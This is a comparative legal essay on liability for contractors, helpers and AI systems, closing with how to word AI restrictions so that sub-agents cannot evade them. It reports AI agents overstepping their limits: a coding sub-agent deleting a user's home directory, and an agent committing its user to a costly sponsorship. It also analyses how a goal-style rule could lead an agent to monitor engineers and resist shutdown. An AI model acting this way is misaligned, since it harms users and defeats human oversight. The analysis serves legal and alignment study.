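Conscious patients are often in much the same position. Jackson was in the only civilian hospital north of Anchorage with an emergency room, so even if he had read the sign, he had nowhere else to go. The hospital in *Simmons* argued that patients don't care whether a doctor is an employee or a contractor. This is probably true, and it is a good reason not to pretend that they rely on the doctor's employment status. It is also a good objection to disclaimers, because telling patients something that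 cannot affect their decision gives them no real choice about the risk.

Some emergency patients do choose their hospital. The woman who died in *Clark* drove past another hospital during an asthma attack, apparently because of the advertising and reputation of the one she preferred. Even so, a notice at the admissions desk would have reached her too late to affect her choice.

Disclosure is easier to defend for planned treatment. Somebody who books a hip replacement two months ahead can compare hospitals, ask who employs the anaesthetist and check the insurance. A notice that the anaesthetist is a contractor does little to help if every hospital nearby uses the same outside firm, but otherwise the patient can act on it. To rely on the notice, a hospital should have to send it while the patient can still book elsewhere.

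## How German and other civil-law systems treat helpers

The German Civil Code makes a party to a contract liable for the fault of anyone it uses to perform that contract, whether an employee or a contractor. A hospital that contracts with a patient for a hip replacement is therefore liable for the anaesthetist's fault, whoever employs the anaesthetist. But the code is unusually lenient when the victim has no contract with the employer, which can then escape liability even for its own employee by proving that it chose and supervised him well.

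Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands have civil-law systems, in which private law is based more on a code than on past judgments. Their lawyers call the person who does the work a helper, and the person who uses the helper a principal.

### One fall in a hospital

The University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, a list of German judgments in English, includes a 1951 case that shows how both halves of the code work. A local medical union referred a man to a hospital, where a doctor gave him a local anaesthetic without advising him to lie down. He lost consciousness and fell.

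The man's contract claim relied on § 278. The court found a contract for his benefit, so the hospital was liable for the doctor's fault. His tort claim relied on § 831, and the hospital avoided liability by proving that it had not been careless itself. At the time, German law allowed damages for pain and suffering only in tort. If the man had lost 10,000 marks in earnings and a court had valued his pain at 5,000, the hospital would have owed the 10,000, and he could have claimed the 5,000 only from the doctor. A 2002 reform extended damages for pain and suffering to contract claims, so today the hospital would owe the full 15,000.

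Section 831 applies only to a helper who is bound by the principal's instructions, as employees always are, according to Rüfner (2012), in *§ 831 BGB und die Haftung für Hilfspersonen / Tatbestände der Gefährdungshaftung*. The helper must have unlawfully injured somebody in carrying out the task, not merely during it. The law then presumes that the principal was careless in choosing, equipping or supervising the helper. According to Bezzenberger (2005), in *§ 831 I BGB Schadensersatz-Haftung für Verrichtungsgehilfen*, the principal can avoid liability by proving either that it was careful or that its carelessness did not cause the injury.

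The presumption helps victims by requiring a German employer to produce evidence that it chose its employee well. Montgomery, by contrast, had to find evidence that the freight broker chose its carrier carelessly. § 831 also doesn't require the helper to be at fault, so an employer may be liable for harm done by a worker too mentally ill to be blamed for it.

Wicke (2012), in *Vicarious Liability*, traces the idea behind section 278 to the Roman jurist Gaius, who discussed a column that broke while a contractor was moving it. Gaius thought the contractor should be liable for the fault of the people he had used as well as for his own. Section 831 came from the nineteenth-century belief that nobody should be liable in tort without being at fault.

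| Question | Tort, § 831 | Contract, § 278 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a helper? | Someone bound by the principal's instructions | Anyone the principal uses to perform the obligation, including a contractor |
| Must the helper be at fault? | No, but the act must be unlawful | Yes |
| Can the principal escape by proving careful selection and supervision? | Yes | No |
| Who can claim? | Anyone the helper injures | Someone to whom the principal already owed an obligation |

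Suppose a roofing firm's employee, whom the firm chose and supervised well, carelessly drops two tiles. One hits the householder who hired the firm, and the other hits a passer-by. In Germany, the firm must pay the householder but can defeat the passer-by's claim, leaving the passer-by to sue the employee. In England, the firm would be vicariously liable to both. The passer-by cannot sue the householder under § 831 either, because the firm does not take the householder's instructions about how to work.

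### The linoleum roll and the vegetable leaf

German judges soon found this hard to accept. *RGZ 78, 239 VI. Civil Senate (VI 240/11) Linoleumrollen -decision*, published in translation by the University of Texas School of Law, is a 1911 case about a woman who went to a department store to buy floor covering. The sales assistant moved two rolls of linoleum aside to reach the one she wanted and did not secure them. They fell and knocked her and her child to the floor. She had not yet bought anything, so there was no contract.

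The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, applied § 278 anyway. It reasoned that her request to see the linoleum, and the assistant's agreement to show it, created a relationship similar to a contract, in which each side had to protect the other's health and property. The store had used the assistant to perform that duty, so it was liable for his fault. The court said that under § 831, a store could avoid liability by proving its own care, leaving her with only a claim against the "usually impecunious employee".

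Lawyers call this pre-contractual liability *culpa in contrahendo*, or fault in making a contract. Rudolf von Jhering proposed it in 1861 for a different purpose, to protect people who relied on declarations that turned out to be invalid. According to *Culpa in Contrahendo* (Max-EuP 2012), the courts extended it to overcome the weaknesses of German tort law.

The 1911 judgment concerned a customer, and a 1976 judgment extended similar protection to a customer's child (*BGHZ 66, 51 VIII. Civil Senate (VIII ZR 246/74) Gemüseblatt -decision*, also in the University of Texas School of Law's collection). A fourteen-year-old girl was in a small self-service store with her mother. While her mother stood at the till, the girl went round to the packing counter to help, slipped on a vegetable leaf and fell. The store could not prove that it had taken all necessary care to keep the floor safe.

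The Federal Court of Justice, the Reichsgericht's successor, held that the girl had no pre-contractual relationship of her own with the store because she had never meant to buy anything. But she could rely on her mother's, because the mother was responsible for her and the store could see that the mother would expect the same protection for her child as for herself. The court left open whether a friend who came along to help a customer would have the same right. It upheld an award of three-quarters of the girl's financial losses and attributed the rest to her own fault.

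The court openly acknowledged that she wanted a claim based on contract because it avoided the excuse in § 831, put the burden of proof on the store and had a thirty-year time limit. The time limit mattered most here, because the lower court had also found the store liable in tort but had rejected part of her claim as too late. The excuse of careful selection did not defeat her tort claim, so the case is weaker evidence against § 831 than its fame suggests.

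Someone who enters a shop only to shelter from the rain, or to reach the next street, gets no pre-contractual protection, even if they slip on the same leaf. The court admitted that this distinction may depend on intentions nobody expressed. It is about as hard to explain to the injured person as the distinction between Lady Hale's three ten-year-old swimmers. In 2002 parliament wrote pre-contractual duties into the code and gave contract and tort claims the same ordinary time limit. The shared time limit removed much of the advantage the girl had needed, but the rules on helpers still differ for customers and passers-by.

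### Duties to organise and to supervise

Neither judgment solved the problem of large companies, where the head of a roofing company with 300 workers, for example, doesn't choose them personally. Early German decisions let such a company escape liability by proving that it had carefully chosen the manager who hired the worker who caused the harm, so this defence became easier to prove as the company grew.

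The courts responded with the idea of organisational fault. Under § 823, the general provision on tort, a company has its own duty to organise its business so that someone properly selects, instructs and checks the staff. A roofing company that has never made anyone responsible for checking safety nets has broken this duty, even if it chose every manager with care. The victim can then claim under § 823 without relying on § 831. In 1967 the justice ministry proposed removing the excuse from § 831, but parliament never did.

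Contractors fall outside § 831, so a stranger injured by one must usually rely on § 823 too. In *Article 29 (1) CSDDD*, a comparison of five countries' rules on liability for other people's torts, Wais (2025) explains that a safety duty typically falls on someone who has caused a hazard or can control one. If that person gives the task to a contractor, the duty becomes one to select, instruct and supervise the contractor. Hiring a contractor does not by itself create a safety duty. A manufacturer that orders parts from an independent supplier normally owes the supplier's victims nothing, because the supplier causes the danger and can best control it.

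Lord Blackburn began with a similar premise in *Hughes*, but he thought handing over the work left the owner's duty unchanged. In German tort law, handing it over reduces the duty to roughly what American law requires of a hirer who chooses a contractor or keeps some control over the work. This reduced duty is also close to the one Gleeson thought the council owed in *Leichhardt*.

Neighbours can have a stronger claim under property law. In a case decided by the Federal Court of Justice in 2018, a roofer working with a flame on a flat roof started a fire that destroyed the house and damaged the one next door. The roofer was insolvent. The court extended § 906, a rule about interference between neighbouring plots, and held that the homeowners had to compensate for the damage next door even though they had chosen the roofer carefully. This is close to the English result in *Hughes*, but only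 people with an interest in the neighbouring land can claim, so the rule would not help a passer-by with a broken shoulder.

### France, Switzerland and the Netherlands

In French law, careful selection is no defence. A principal is liable for harm that subordinates cause in the functions it has given them, and the victim need not prove that the principal was at fault. The rule is in article 1242 of the Civil Code, which was numbered 1384 until a 2016 reform left its substance unchanged. The French roofing firm must therefore compensate the passer-by for its employee's carelessness. But an independent roofer is not the householder's subordinate, so French law protects strangers hardly better than German law does when a contractor causes the harm. French law also makes whoever has custody of a thing strictly liable for harm it causes, but a contractor who takes charge of the tiles will normally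 have custody of them instead of the householder.

Swiss law looks more like German law. Under article 55 of the Swiss Confederation's *Code of Obligations*, an employer is liable for its employees and "ancillary staff" unless it proves that it "took all due care to avoid a damage of this type", or that due care would have made no difference. Omnilex's *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*, which includes changes up to January 2026, has the same wording. An employer that shows only that it picked a good worker may not have met this standard, since due care could also include better equipment or an extra inspection.

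Under Article 101 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, which covers contracts, a person who delegates an obligation to a helper is liable for the damage the helper causes, even if the delegation was authorised. Lawbrary's *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code* adds that the parties can limit or exclude this liability in advance. A business operating under an official licence can exclude it only for minor negligence, which fits the Californian idea that a licence brings duties a carrier cannot delegate.

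Swiss law also makes the owner of a building liable, under article 58, for harm caused by defective construction or inadequate maintenance. The owner can then reclaim the money from whoever was responsible. If a tile falls because a roofer fixed it badly last year, the owner must compensate an injured passer-by, even if the owner chose the roofer carefully. If the roofer drops the tile while working, article 58 may not apply, because the building's condition may not have caused the harm. Under article 44, a court can reduce the damages if the person liable did not cause the harm deliberately or through gross negligence and full payment would leave them in financial hardship. The victim then bears the rest of the loss.

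The Dutch Civil Code goes further than the other codes in imposing liability for contractors. Article 6:170 makes principals liable for their subordinates and allows no excuse. Article 6:171 makes a business liable for the fault of a contractor who does work for it in the exercise of that business. If a roofing firm gives part of a job to a self-employed roofer who injures a passer-by, the firm is liable because roofing is its business. A bakery that hires the same roofer to mend its own roof is probably not liable, and a private householder is not liable because she has no business.

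Article 6:171 exists because an outsider often cannot tell whether the person who caused the harm was the firm's employee or a contractor. Dutch courts apply it narrowly and ask whether the contractor and the business appear to outsiders as a kind of unit. This resembles the American emergency-room cases, but the Dutch victim does not have to show reliance, which would be impossible for a person hit by a tile.

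Of the five countries Wais compares, he thinks Austria is the strictest toward people who hire contractors. Under § 1315 of the Austrian code, a principal is liable for a helper who is habitually unfit or whom he knows to be dangerous. The prevailing case law applies this even to helpers who don't take instructions, though scholars disagree. But Austria is strict mainly about unfit contractors, because the principal is liable only for mistakes connected with the helper's unfitness. If a competent roofer is careless once, an Austrian householder is no more likely to be liable than a German one.

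The table assumes that the business chose and supervised its helper carefully, and leaves out special rules for neighbours and owners of buildings.

| System | Employee injures a stranger | Contractor injures a stranger | Contractor injures the business's customer while performing the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Not liable if it proves its care | Not liable | Liable |
| France | Liable | Generally not liable | Liable |
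| Switzerland | Not liable if it proves all due care | Generally not liable | Liable unless the contract excludes it |
| Netherlands | Liable | Liable if the work is part of its own business | Liable |

The European Group on Tort Law's *Principles of European Tort Law* roughly follows the French position. Article 6:102 makes a person liable for helpers who fall below the required standard of conduct while acting within their functions, but does not count an independent contractor as a helper. The Principles are a proposal for future law and bind no court. The Institute for European Tort Law's *Principles of European Tort Law* describes plans to revise and expand them. Under a separate set of European principles on contract law, a party remains responsible for performance that it entrusts to somebody else, so the two sets together also distinguish customers from strangers.

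### Whether the excuse leaves victims unpaid

The best-known German cases contain little evidence that the excuse of careful selection left people without compensation, although the courts clearly feared it would. In 1911 the Reichsgericht was describing what would happen if the store proved its care. The girl who slipped on the leaf had a good tort claim but brought it too late. The hospital patient in 1951 lost part of his claim against the hospital because of the excuse, but he could still claim that part from the doctor, who could probably have paid it.

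Wicke says the excuse hardly matters in practice. He admires the "impressive display of ingenuity" with which German courts avoid it, and reports that in Spain, whose code also presumes fault, principals find it virtually impossible to rebut the presumption. He gives no figures. His point supports critics of the excuse as much as its defenders, because a rule that judges have worked around for a century will decide few cases.

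Most of the workarounds do not help a stranger injured by a contractor. Section 278 requires an existing relationship, organisational fault concerns the company's own business, and a hirer can meet a safety duty by carefully selecting, instructing and supervising the contractor. Suppose careless contractors injure 1,000 strangers a year, the contractor cannot pay in 50 of those cases, and the hirer was careful in 40 of the 50. The excuse for careful hirers then leaves 40 people without compensation. If compulsory insurance for contractors reduced the 50 cases to 5, the excuse would affect at most 5 people. German and French hirers can be right that the rule rarely hurts anyone, as long as contractors are insured.

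Another approach is to make the helper easier to sue. L&E Global's *Belgium* describes a reform, approved in February 2024, that changed subcontractors' near-immunity from claims by the main contractor's customers. This helps a customer whose main contractor has gone bankrupt, but only if the subcontractor can pay.

### Relationship or danger

The German code suggests that some hirers should answer for helpers they chose carefully because of a prior relationship with the injured person, not because the work is dangerous. Displaying linoleum in a shop is very safe, but the shop had a relationship with its customer before the accident, so under § 278 it could not avoid liability by showing that it had chosen its helper carefully. A property owner who has a contractor do risky work beside a public street has no such relationship with passers-by, and need only choose and supervise the contractor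 well. This supports Sumption's explanation of the school and hospital cases.

German law supports the case for relationships less than it seems to, because German judges had a strong reason to find them. They needed a way round § 831, much as the House of Lords in *Wilsons* needed a way round the doctrine of common employment. A French judge could hold the department store liable for its assistant without deciding whether the customer had begun to make a contract. Still, part of the case does not depend on § 831, because § 278 was in the code before any of the workarounds, and Wicke finds the same rule for contracts throughout Europe, including in countries whose tort law already makes employers strictly liable for their employees.

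A prior relationship with the injured person cannot explain every case of liability. The Swiss owner of a badly maintained building is liable to any passer-by, and the Dutch roofing firm is liable to people it has never met. Wicke describes a Roman rule that, for reasons of public interest, made whoever lived in a house liable when something thrown or poured from its windows injured someone below. These rules depend on who controls the building or whose business the work is part of, and they apply even if the work is not especially dangerous.

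German law deals with special danger mainly through separate statutes. The keeper of a car, for example, is generally liable to a pedestrian the car injures, without proof that anyone was careless. This avoids the mismatch in the English test for extra-hazardous work, which depends on special danger but still requires the victim to prove carelessness.

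## When the work is handed to an AI system

The common-law and civil-law rules on contractors and helpers assume that the work goes to a person. If a radiologist carelessly misses a tumour, she commits a tort, and the hospital that employs her is vicariously liable. If software reads the scan instead, there may be nobody in the radiologist's position. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a tort or pay damages, and a hospital cannot be vicariously liable for a tort that nobody committed.

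The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, took this view in its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, published in July 2026. The Statement covers accidental harm under English private law. It does not bind courts, but Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) predicts that it will influence judges, who have had very few such cases. The consultation draft dealt only with vicarious liability. The final version added non-delegable duties, which matter more here because they don't require the delegate to have committed a tort.

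### The hospital's diagnostic tool

The Statement's main example is an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which buys a diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it on patients. The trust cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect in the tool is the developer's fault. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, attributes this to diagnosis being an integral part of the care the trust has taken on. This reasoning closely follows *Woodland*. The trust can then seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute, or rely on an indemnity if its contract includes one.

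Suppose the tool misses a tumour, treatment starts eight months late and the patient's damages are £400,000. The trust's liability depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Why the trust is liable | Can it recover from the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| One of its radiologists signed off the result without looking at the scan | Vicarious liability for the radiologist | Only if the developer was careless too |
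| It bought a tool that nobody had tested on patients like these | Its own carelessness | Only if the developer was careless too |
| The developer knew the tool missed small tumours and did not warn the trust | Non-delegable duty | Yes |
| The tool failed although the trust, its staff and the developer had all been careful | Unclear | Probably only under an indemnity |

The table takes contracts into account only in the last row, where they matter most. If a trust had to pay for an error nobody could have prevented, it might have to bear the whole £400,000 itself, because a careful developer may not share its liability to the patient.

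It is doubtful that the trust would have to pay at all in that case, because everyone took care. A careful hirer can be liable under any non-delegable duty, so the question is whether somebody else must have been careless. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the duty as covering harm from the negligence of the party who performs the outsourced function. Law firms' accounts of the Statement don't settle the question, because they concern the care taken by the person who owes the duty. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that a trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the person who owes the duty is likely to be liable even if they were not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

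Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises that a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its tool was defective. It also warns that a claim may fail if a clinician reasonably relied on wrong output from the tool. These points are hard to reconcile unless "defective" means that somebody made the tool carelessly.

### If everybody was careful

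One solution is to judge the tool's output as if a person had produced it. Ayres and Balkin (2024) make the best argument for this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They reason that AI programs have no intentions, so the law should hold the people who use them to objective standards, and that people should not get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". A court already compares a radiologist's work with that of a reasonable radiologist, whatever she was thinking. It could judge the tool's reading by the same standard, and hold the trust liable if a reasonable radiologist would have seen the tumour.

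Ayres and Balkin do not always take the comparison with people that far. When a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not research a story. Liability then depends on whether the model's designers took reasonable care. Applying that approach to the hospital would bring back the problem of the careful developer.

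Another solution is to treat the AI tool as equipment, which the trust must choose, test and maintain with care. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a chip of metal flew off a badly made tool and injured a worker's eye. The House of Lords held that his employer was not liable, because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and could not have discovered the defect. Parliament reversed the rule for employees ten years later, but only for defects that are somebody's fault. The statute does not cover patients, and even if it did, it would not help them when an error was nobody's fault.

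Strict liability would avoid the problem by making the trust or the developer pay for the tool's errors without proof of carelessness. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 already makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but Clyde & Co think it probably doesn't cover a chatbot, though it might cover a scanner with built-in AI. A patient's claim could therefore depend on whether the same software came inside a machine. The Law Commission is reviewing the definition of a product. *Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems* proposes strict liability for highly capable AI agents, along with capital requirements modelled on those for banks.

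These rules would give the trust very different incentives. Suppose that out of 100 tumours of one kind, the trust's radiologists miss ten, three of them carelessly. The tool misses five, two of which a careful radiologist would have caught. Each miss costs a patient £400,000, and both the trust and the developer are careful.

| Rule for the tool | Trust pays if radiologists read the scans | Trust pays if the tool reads them |
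|---|---|---|
| Treat it as equipment | £1.2 million | Nothing |
| Judge its output as a person's | £1.2 million | £0.8 million |
| Strict liability | £1.2 million | £2 million |

Strict liability for the tool alone would encourage the trust to keep using radiologists, who miss twice as many tumours. Extending it to radiologists would remove that incentive but make the trust liable for every wrong diagnosis. The equipment rule encourages the trust to switch to the tool, but would do so even if the tool were no better than the radiologists. It also denies compensation to the two patients whose tumours a careful radiologist would have caught.

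The best rule for a hospital is probably to judge an AI system's output as if a person had produced it. The patient's rights would then be the same whether a person or an AI system read the scan, and the trust would save money by using a tool that makes fewer bad mistakes. The rule also fits the idea that the trust undertook to provide a careful diagnosis, although a court would have to accept that a reading can be careless even when no person was careless.

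### Comparing a machine with a person

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that courts could make such comparisons for long. Suppose a court calls a diagnostic model negligent only if it makes more errors than competent doctors do. Once nearly all competent doctors use the model, their error rate is the same as the model's, so the court can never find it negligent.

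This is a good objection to comparing error rates, but a court could instead ask an independent radiologist whether the tumour was visible on the scan. That works as long as some radiologists still read scans without the tool. The legal standard may also rise as tools improve, since the Statement suggests that a radiologist could be negligent for not using a very effective one.

Ramakrishnan's objection is stronger for general-purpose systems. He imagines an AI assistant that runs a house and malfunctions, burning the house down. No human occupation is an obvious comparison. To compare the assistant with other AI systems, a court would have to decide which models count and whether to include the software around them.

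He also argues that a court could excuse a careless developer by concentrating on the model's behaviour. Suppose a developer connects a model to an unreliable database, so the model's answer to a user describes a poisonous mushroom as edible. The model's reliance on the database might have been reasonable, but the developer should still be liable if it supplied the database carelessly. A developer whose liability depended on the model's behaviour might also train it to refuse suspicious requests even where checking users' identities would prevent more misuse.

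Ramakrishnan therefore prefers to make liability depend on whether the developer was careless, with a rule to help victims prove it. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the victim could go to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The rule resembles the presumption in *Srithong*, where tar leaked through a ceiling. It would help victims who cannot see how a company trained and tested its model. A jury could still find that the developer had been careful, so the rule would reduce the number of uncompensated victims but would not settle who pays when an error was no one's fault.

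His approach seems right for developers, who may never have dealt with the patient. Judging the output seems right for hospitals because they accepted the patient for treatment.

### Unforeseeable errors and AB 316

Developers may argue that nobody could have predicted what their system did. Mandagere reports that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the type of failure very hard to predict. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers should not escape liability merely because the exact path to the harm was new or obscure. That is reasonable, since a developer can foresee that a diagnostic tool will miss some tumours without knowing which ones. But foreseeing that errors will happen does not prove that the developer neglected a precaution.

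California's statute AB 316 bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence, according to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026). A hospital therefore cannot defeat a patient's claim just by showing that the AI tool it used acted on its own. The patient must still establish a ground of liability, and if that ground is negligence, the hospital can still argue that nobody was careless.

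English courts may reach a similar result without a statute. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, which represents injured people's lawyers, responded to the draft Statement with *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), which warned of a "justice gap" if behaviour that a system learned for itself broke the link between the developer's decisions and the harm. The final Statement compares an autonomous AI system with a child, whose actions usually do not break such a link.

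Victims may still struggle to prove what happened. If a developer should have kept a record of the tool's inputs but did not, a court may view the patient's evidence more generously. Experts may also be able to rerun the tool with different inputs. Neither will help much if the developer has replaced the model and kept no copy.

### An agent with a credit line

An AI system is more like a contractor when it decides how to carry out a task. Yao recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay it, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

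Heyneman chose the goal and the agent chose the steps, much as a householder lets a roofer decide how to fix a roof. Yao would therefore apply the control test that courts use for contractors, and treat the record of the conversation as evidence of what the user had authorised. If the agent departed from its task altogether, Yao would look to the rules about employees who leave their work to run their own errands, and to strict product liability.

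The control test could produce a bad result if courts also borrowed the general rule that people who hire contractors are not liable for the contractors' negligence. Under that rule, the victim can still sue the contractor, who is usually able to pay. An AI agent cannot be sued and can never pay damages. If its user had the same protection as a householder who hires a contractor, a person harmed by the agent would have to prove that the user or the developer was careless, or that a product was defective.

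Holding users responsible for everything their agents do would also be hard on people who had little chance to intervene. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) suggests that a user who carelessly picks an AI agent could be liable for negligent selection, and that if the agent then picks other agents, negligent supervision is the more likely claim. But a user cannot supervise agents while asleep, and few consumers could supervise a large group of them even while awake.

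Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) gives a more general reason to doubt that supervision will be enough. People usually control those who act for them through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these methods may not work on AI agents that act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. This is a good reason to place liability on the companies that build and deploy agents, since they can respond by changing the design, but a weaker reason to place it on a consumer who can only switch the agent off.

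It is even harder to hold anyone liable when an AI agent commits a wrong that looks deliberate. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that is supposed to buy party supplies but defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. Even if the law treated the agent as the user's employee, the fraud would probably fall outside the scope of its employment, so the user would not be liable. The developer might also avoid liability, because negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial losses.

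To fill this gap, he proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents whose acts would be crimes or deliberate torts if a person did them. He cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee. The case for a developer's duty is arguably stronger, because the developer made the agent, while the bank only hired the employee.

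This proposal does not require agreement about whether AI systems have intentions. Ramakrishnan thinks a system that pursues goals has intentions in the relevant sense. Ayres and Balkin think current systems do not, but would have the law presume that these systems intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without making the system a legal person. Under any of these views, a court could treat the agent's false statements as fraud and then ask whether the developer should have prevented them.

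### Too many agents

Developers can also divide a task among several AI agents, much as a building firm divides a job among subcontractors. Each handoff can lose information, add to the cost of checking the work and make it harder to tell which agent caused a mistake. *The Price of Over-Delegation* (Hoshino, 2026) models what happens when developers bear only part of these costs. In the model, a regulator first sets the developers' share, and the developers then decide where to divide a sequence of tasks.

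Suppose one more handoff would save a developer £60 but impose £100 of costs on everyone combined. A developer that bore the full £100 would not make the handoff, but one that bore only half would gain £10 by making it and leave society £40 worse off. Hoshino proves the general result that developers who bear less than the full cost divide the work more than is best for society.

The best share may still be below 100 percent, because enforcing liability costs money. Hoshino finds that the regulator should raise the share until the added benefit no longer exceeds the added enforcement cost. At that point, the remaining loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving the cost would cut the loss to about a quarter. Cheap, reliable records of what each agent did could therefore be very valuable.

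This result supports making developers responsible for the whole chain of agents, provided that courts can trace errors at a reasonable cost. But the result comes from a mathematical model and does not show how large the losses from handoffs are in practice. Splitting up a task can also help, because an AI system may make more mistakes when it has more text to work with.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a way to separate the two effects. Researchers run the same part of a task twice, once from a summary and once from all the earlier work, and compare the failure rates. They then adjust for the summary's advantage of being shorter. The remaining difference is the "handoff tax".

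Suppose an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time with all the earlier work and 88 percent with a summary. The measure uses the negative logarithm of each success rate, about 0.105 for the full version and 0.128 for the summary, so the difference is about 0.023. If separate tests show that the shorter text should have improved the summary's score by 0.050, the handoff tax is 0.073. Without this advantage, the summary would have cut the success rate by about 7 percent, to roughly 84 percent.

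In this example, keeping the work together is slightly better. If the shorter text had been worth 0.100 and the handoff tax had stayed at 0.073, dividing the work would have been better, and a rule that discouraged every handoff would have caused more mistakes.

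## Wording AI restrictions so that delegation does not discharge them

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm by their AI systems, but the systems themselves are guided by rules from their training or instructions. Some of these rules are own-act restrictions, which forbid a system from doing something itself but don't address what others may do for it. An AI system can often start a sub-agent, a second AI system that does part of its task, and the sub-agent may then do the forbidden thing.

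In July 2026 a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) recounts this incident and mentions similar reports, including one of a lost production database. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent that had full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised. Nothing in this account suggests that the first agent was trying to get round an instruction. A restriction can fail simply because the sub-agent never receives it.

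In "Corrigibility" (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked how to design an AI system that lets people switch it off. They wanted the system to have no reason to block the off switch, and they wanted any sub-agents or successors it built to obey the switch too, since shutting down one system achieves little if a copy keeps running. None of the designs they examined met all their requirements. Armstrong later found a similar gap in impact measures, which penalise a system for changing the world too much or gaining too much power. If the measure counts only what the system itself can do, a sub-agent can become powerful without adding to the penalty.

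### Five ways to word a ban

Suppose an online shop asks an AI agent to find out why its order page is slow. The shop does not want the agent to alter the live database that holds customers' orders. The page is slow because the database lacks an index, a kind of lookup table, and adding one would alter the database.

The agent might tell a sub-agent to add the index. It might tell a sub-agent only to make the page faster, and the sub-agent might add the index unasked. It might set up a successor to continue the job after its session ends, and the successor might add the index. Or an engineer at the shop who has never dealt with the agent might add it. The table shows whether the agent has broken its rule in each case, under five possible wordings.

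| Wording | Sub-agent told to add it | Sub-agent adds it unasked | Successor adds it | Unconnected engineer adds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not alter the database | Arguable | No | No | No |
| Do not alter it or cause anyone to alter it | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Take care that those you engage do not alter it | Yes | Only if the agent was careless | Only if the agent was careless | No |
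| Ensure that nobody performing your task alters it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ensure that the database never changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A sensible reader would take "do not alter the database" to also forbid ordering someone else to alter it. American courts similarly treat a hirer who carelessly orders something dangerous as if the hirer had done it. But the wording doesn't address a sub-agent that alters the database without being asked.

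Adding "or cause anyone to alter it" covers changes the agent orders, but the scope of "cause" is unclear. If it includes any change that would not have happened without the agent's action, it covers the unasked sub-agent's change to the database, because the agent started that sub-agent. But it also prohibits the agent from reporting the missing index to an engineer who then adds it, and the shop wanted that report. If "cause" includes only changes the agent intended, the restriction allows both the report and the sub-agent's change.

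The wording "Take care that those you engage do not alter it" resembles a hirer's duty to choose and instruct a contractor carefully. It doesn't cover the agent's own acts, so it has to accompany the simple ban. Suppose the agent clearly passes the ban on to 100 suitable sub-agents and three alter the database anyway. The agent has still complied fully with this wording, so a developer who measured compliance this way could easily miss the three alterations.

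All three changes would breach "Ensure that nobody performing your task alters it". This wording is stricter than a non-delegable duty of care, which a hirer breaches only if somebody was careless. If the shop had labelled the live database as a test copy, and no careful agent could have noticed, the agent would still be in breach if a sub-agent altered it. The strict version is probably better for this ban, because it is easier to tell from logs whether the database changed than whether everyone took care. A drafter might prefer "ensure that everyone performing your task takes reasonable care" for a vaguer restriction, such as one on misleading advice.

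### A limit or a goal

There is a good case for "ensure that the database never changes". The drafter does not have to define causing, engaging or performing a task. No arrangement of sub-agents can fall outside the rule, because it depends only on what happens to the database. And if the harm is terrible enough, people may care only that it doesn't happen.

But the database changes every time a customer places an order, so the rule, taken literally, would require the agent to close the shop. Even with an exception for orders, the engineers' routine updates would put the agent in breach. The agent would have a reason to monitor the engineers and to keep any access that let it block them. It would also have a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot protect the database once it is off. So a ban covering just one database could work against the obedience to an off switch that Soares and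 his co-authors were trying to secure.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished constraints, which limit what a person may do, from goals, which are outcomes to bring about. A constraint against violating rights forbids someone to violate one person's rights even to prevent five other violations, although doing so would serve the goal of having as few violations as possible.

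The same thing can happen with the database. Suppose the agent could rewrite the database's permissions to prevent five engineers from making changes. Rewriting the permissions is itself a change, so "Do not alter the database" forbids it, but an agent that treats an unchanged database as a goal has a reason to do it.

"Ensure that nobody performing your task alters it" also uses the word "ensure", but it remains mostly a limit. An agent can always comply by leaving the database alone and starting no sub-agents, whatever the engineers do. Once a sub-agent is running, the duty becomes more like a goal, because the agent has to watch the sub-agent and perhaps stop it. This burden extends only to systems the agent chose to start.

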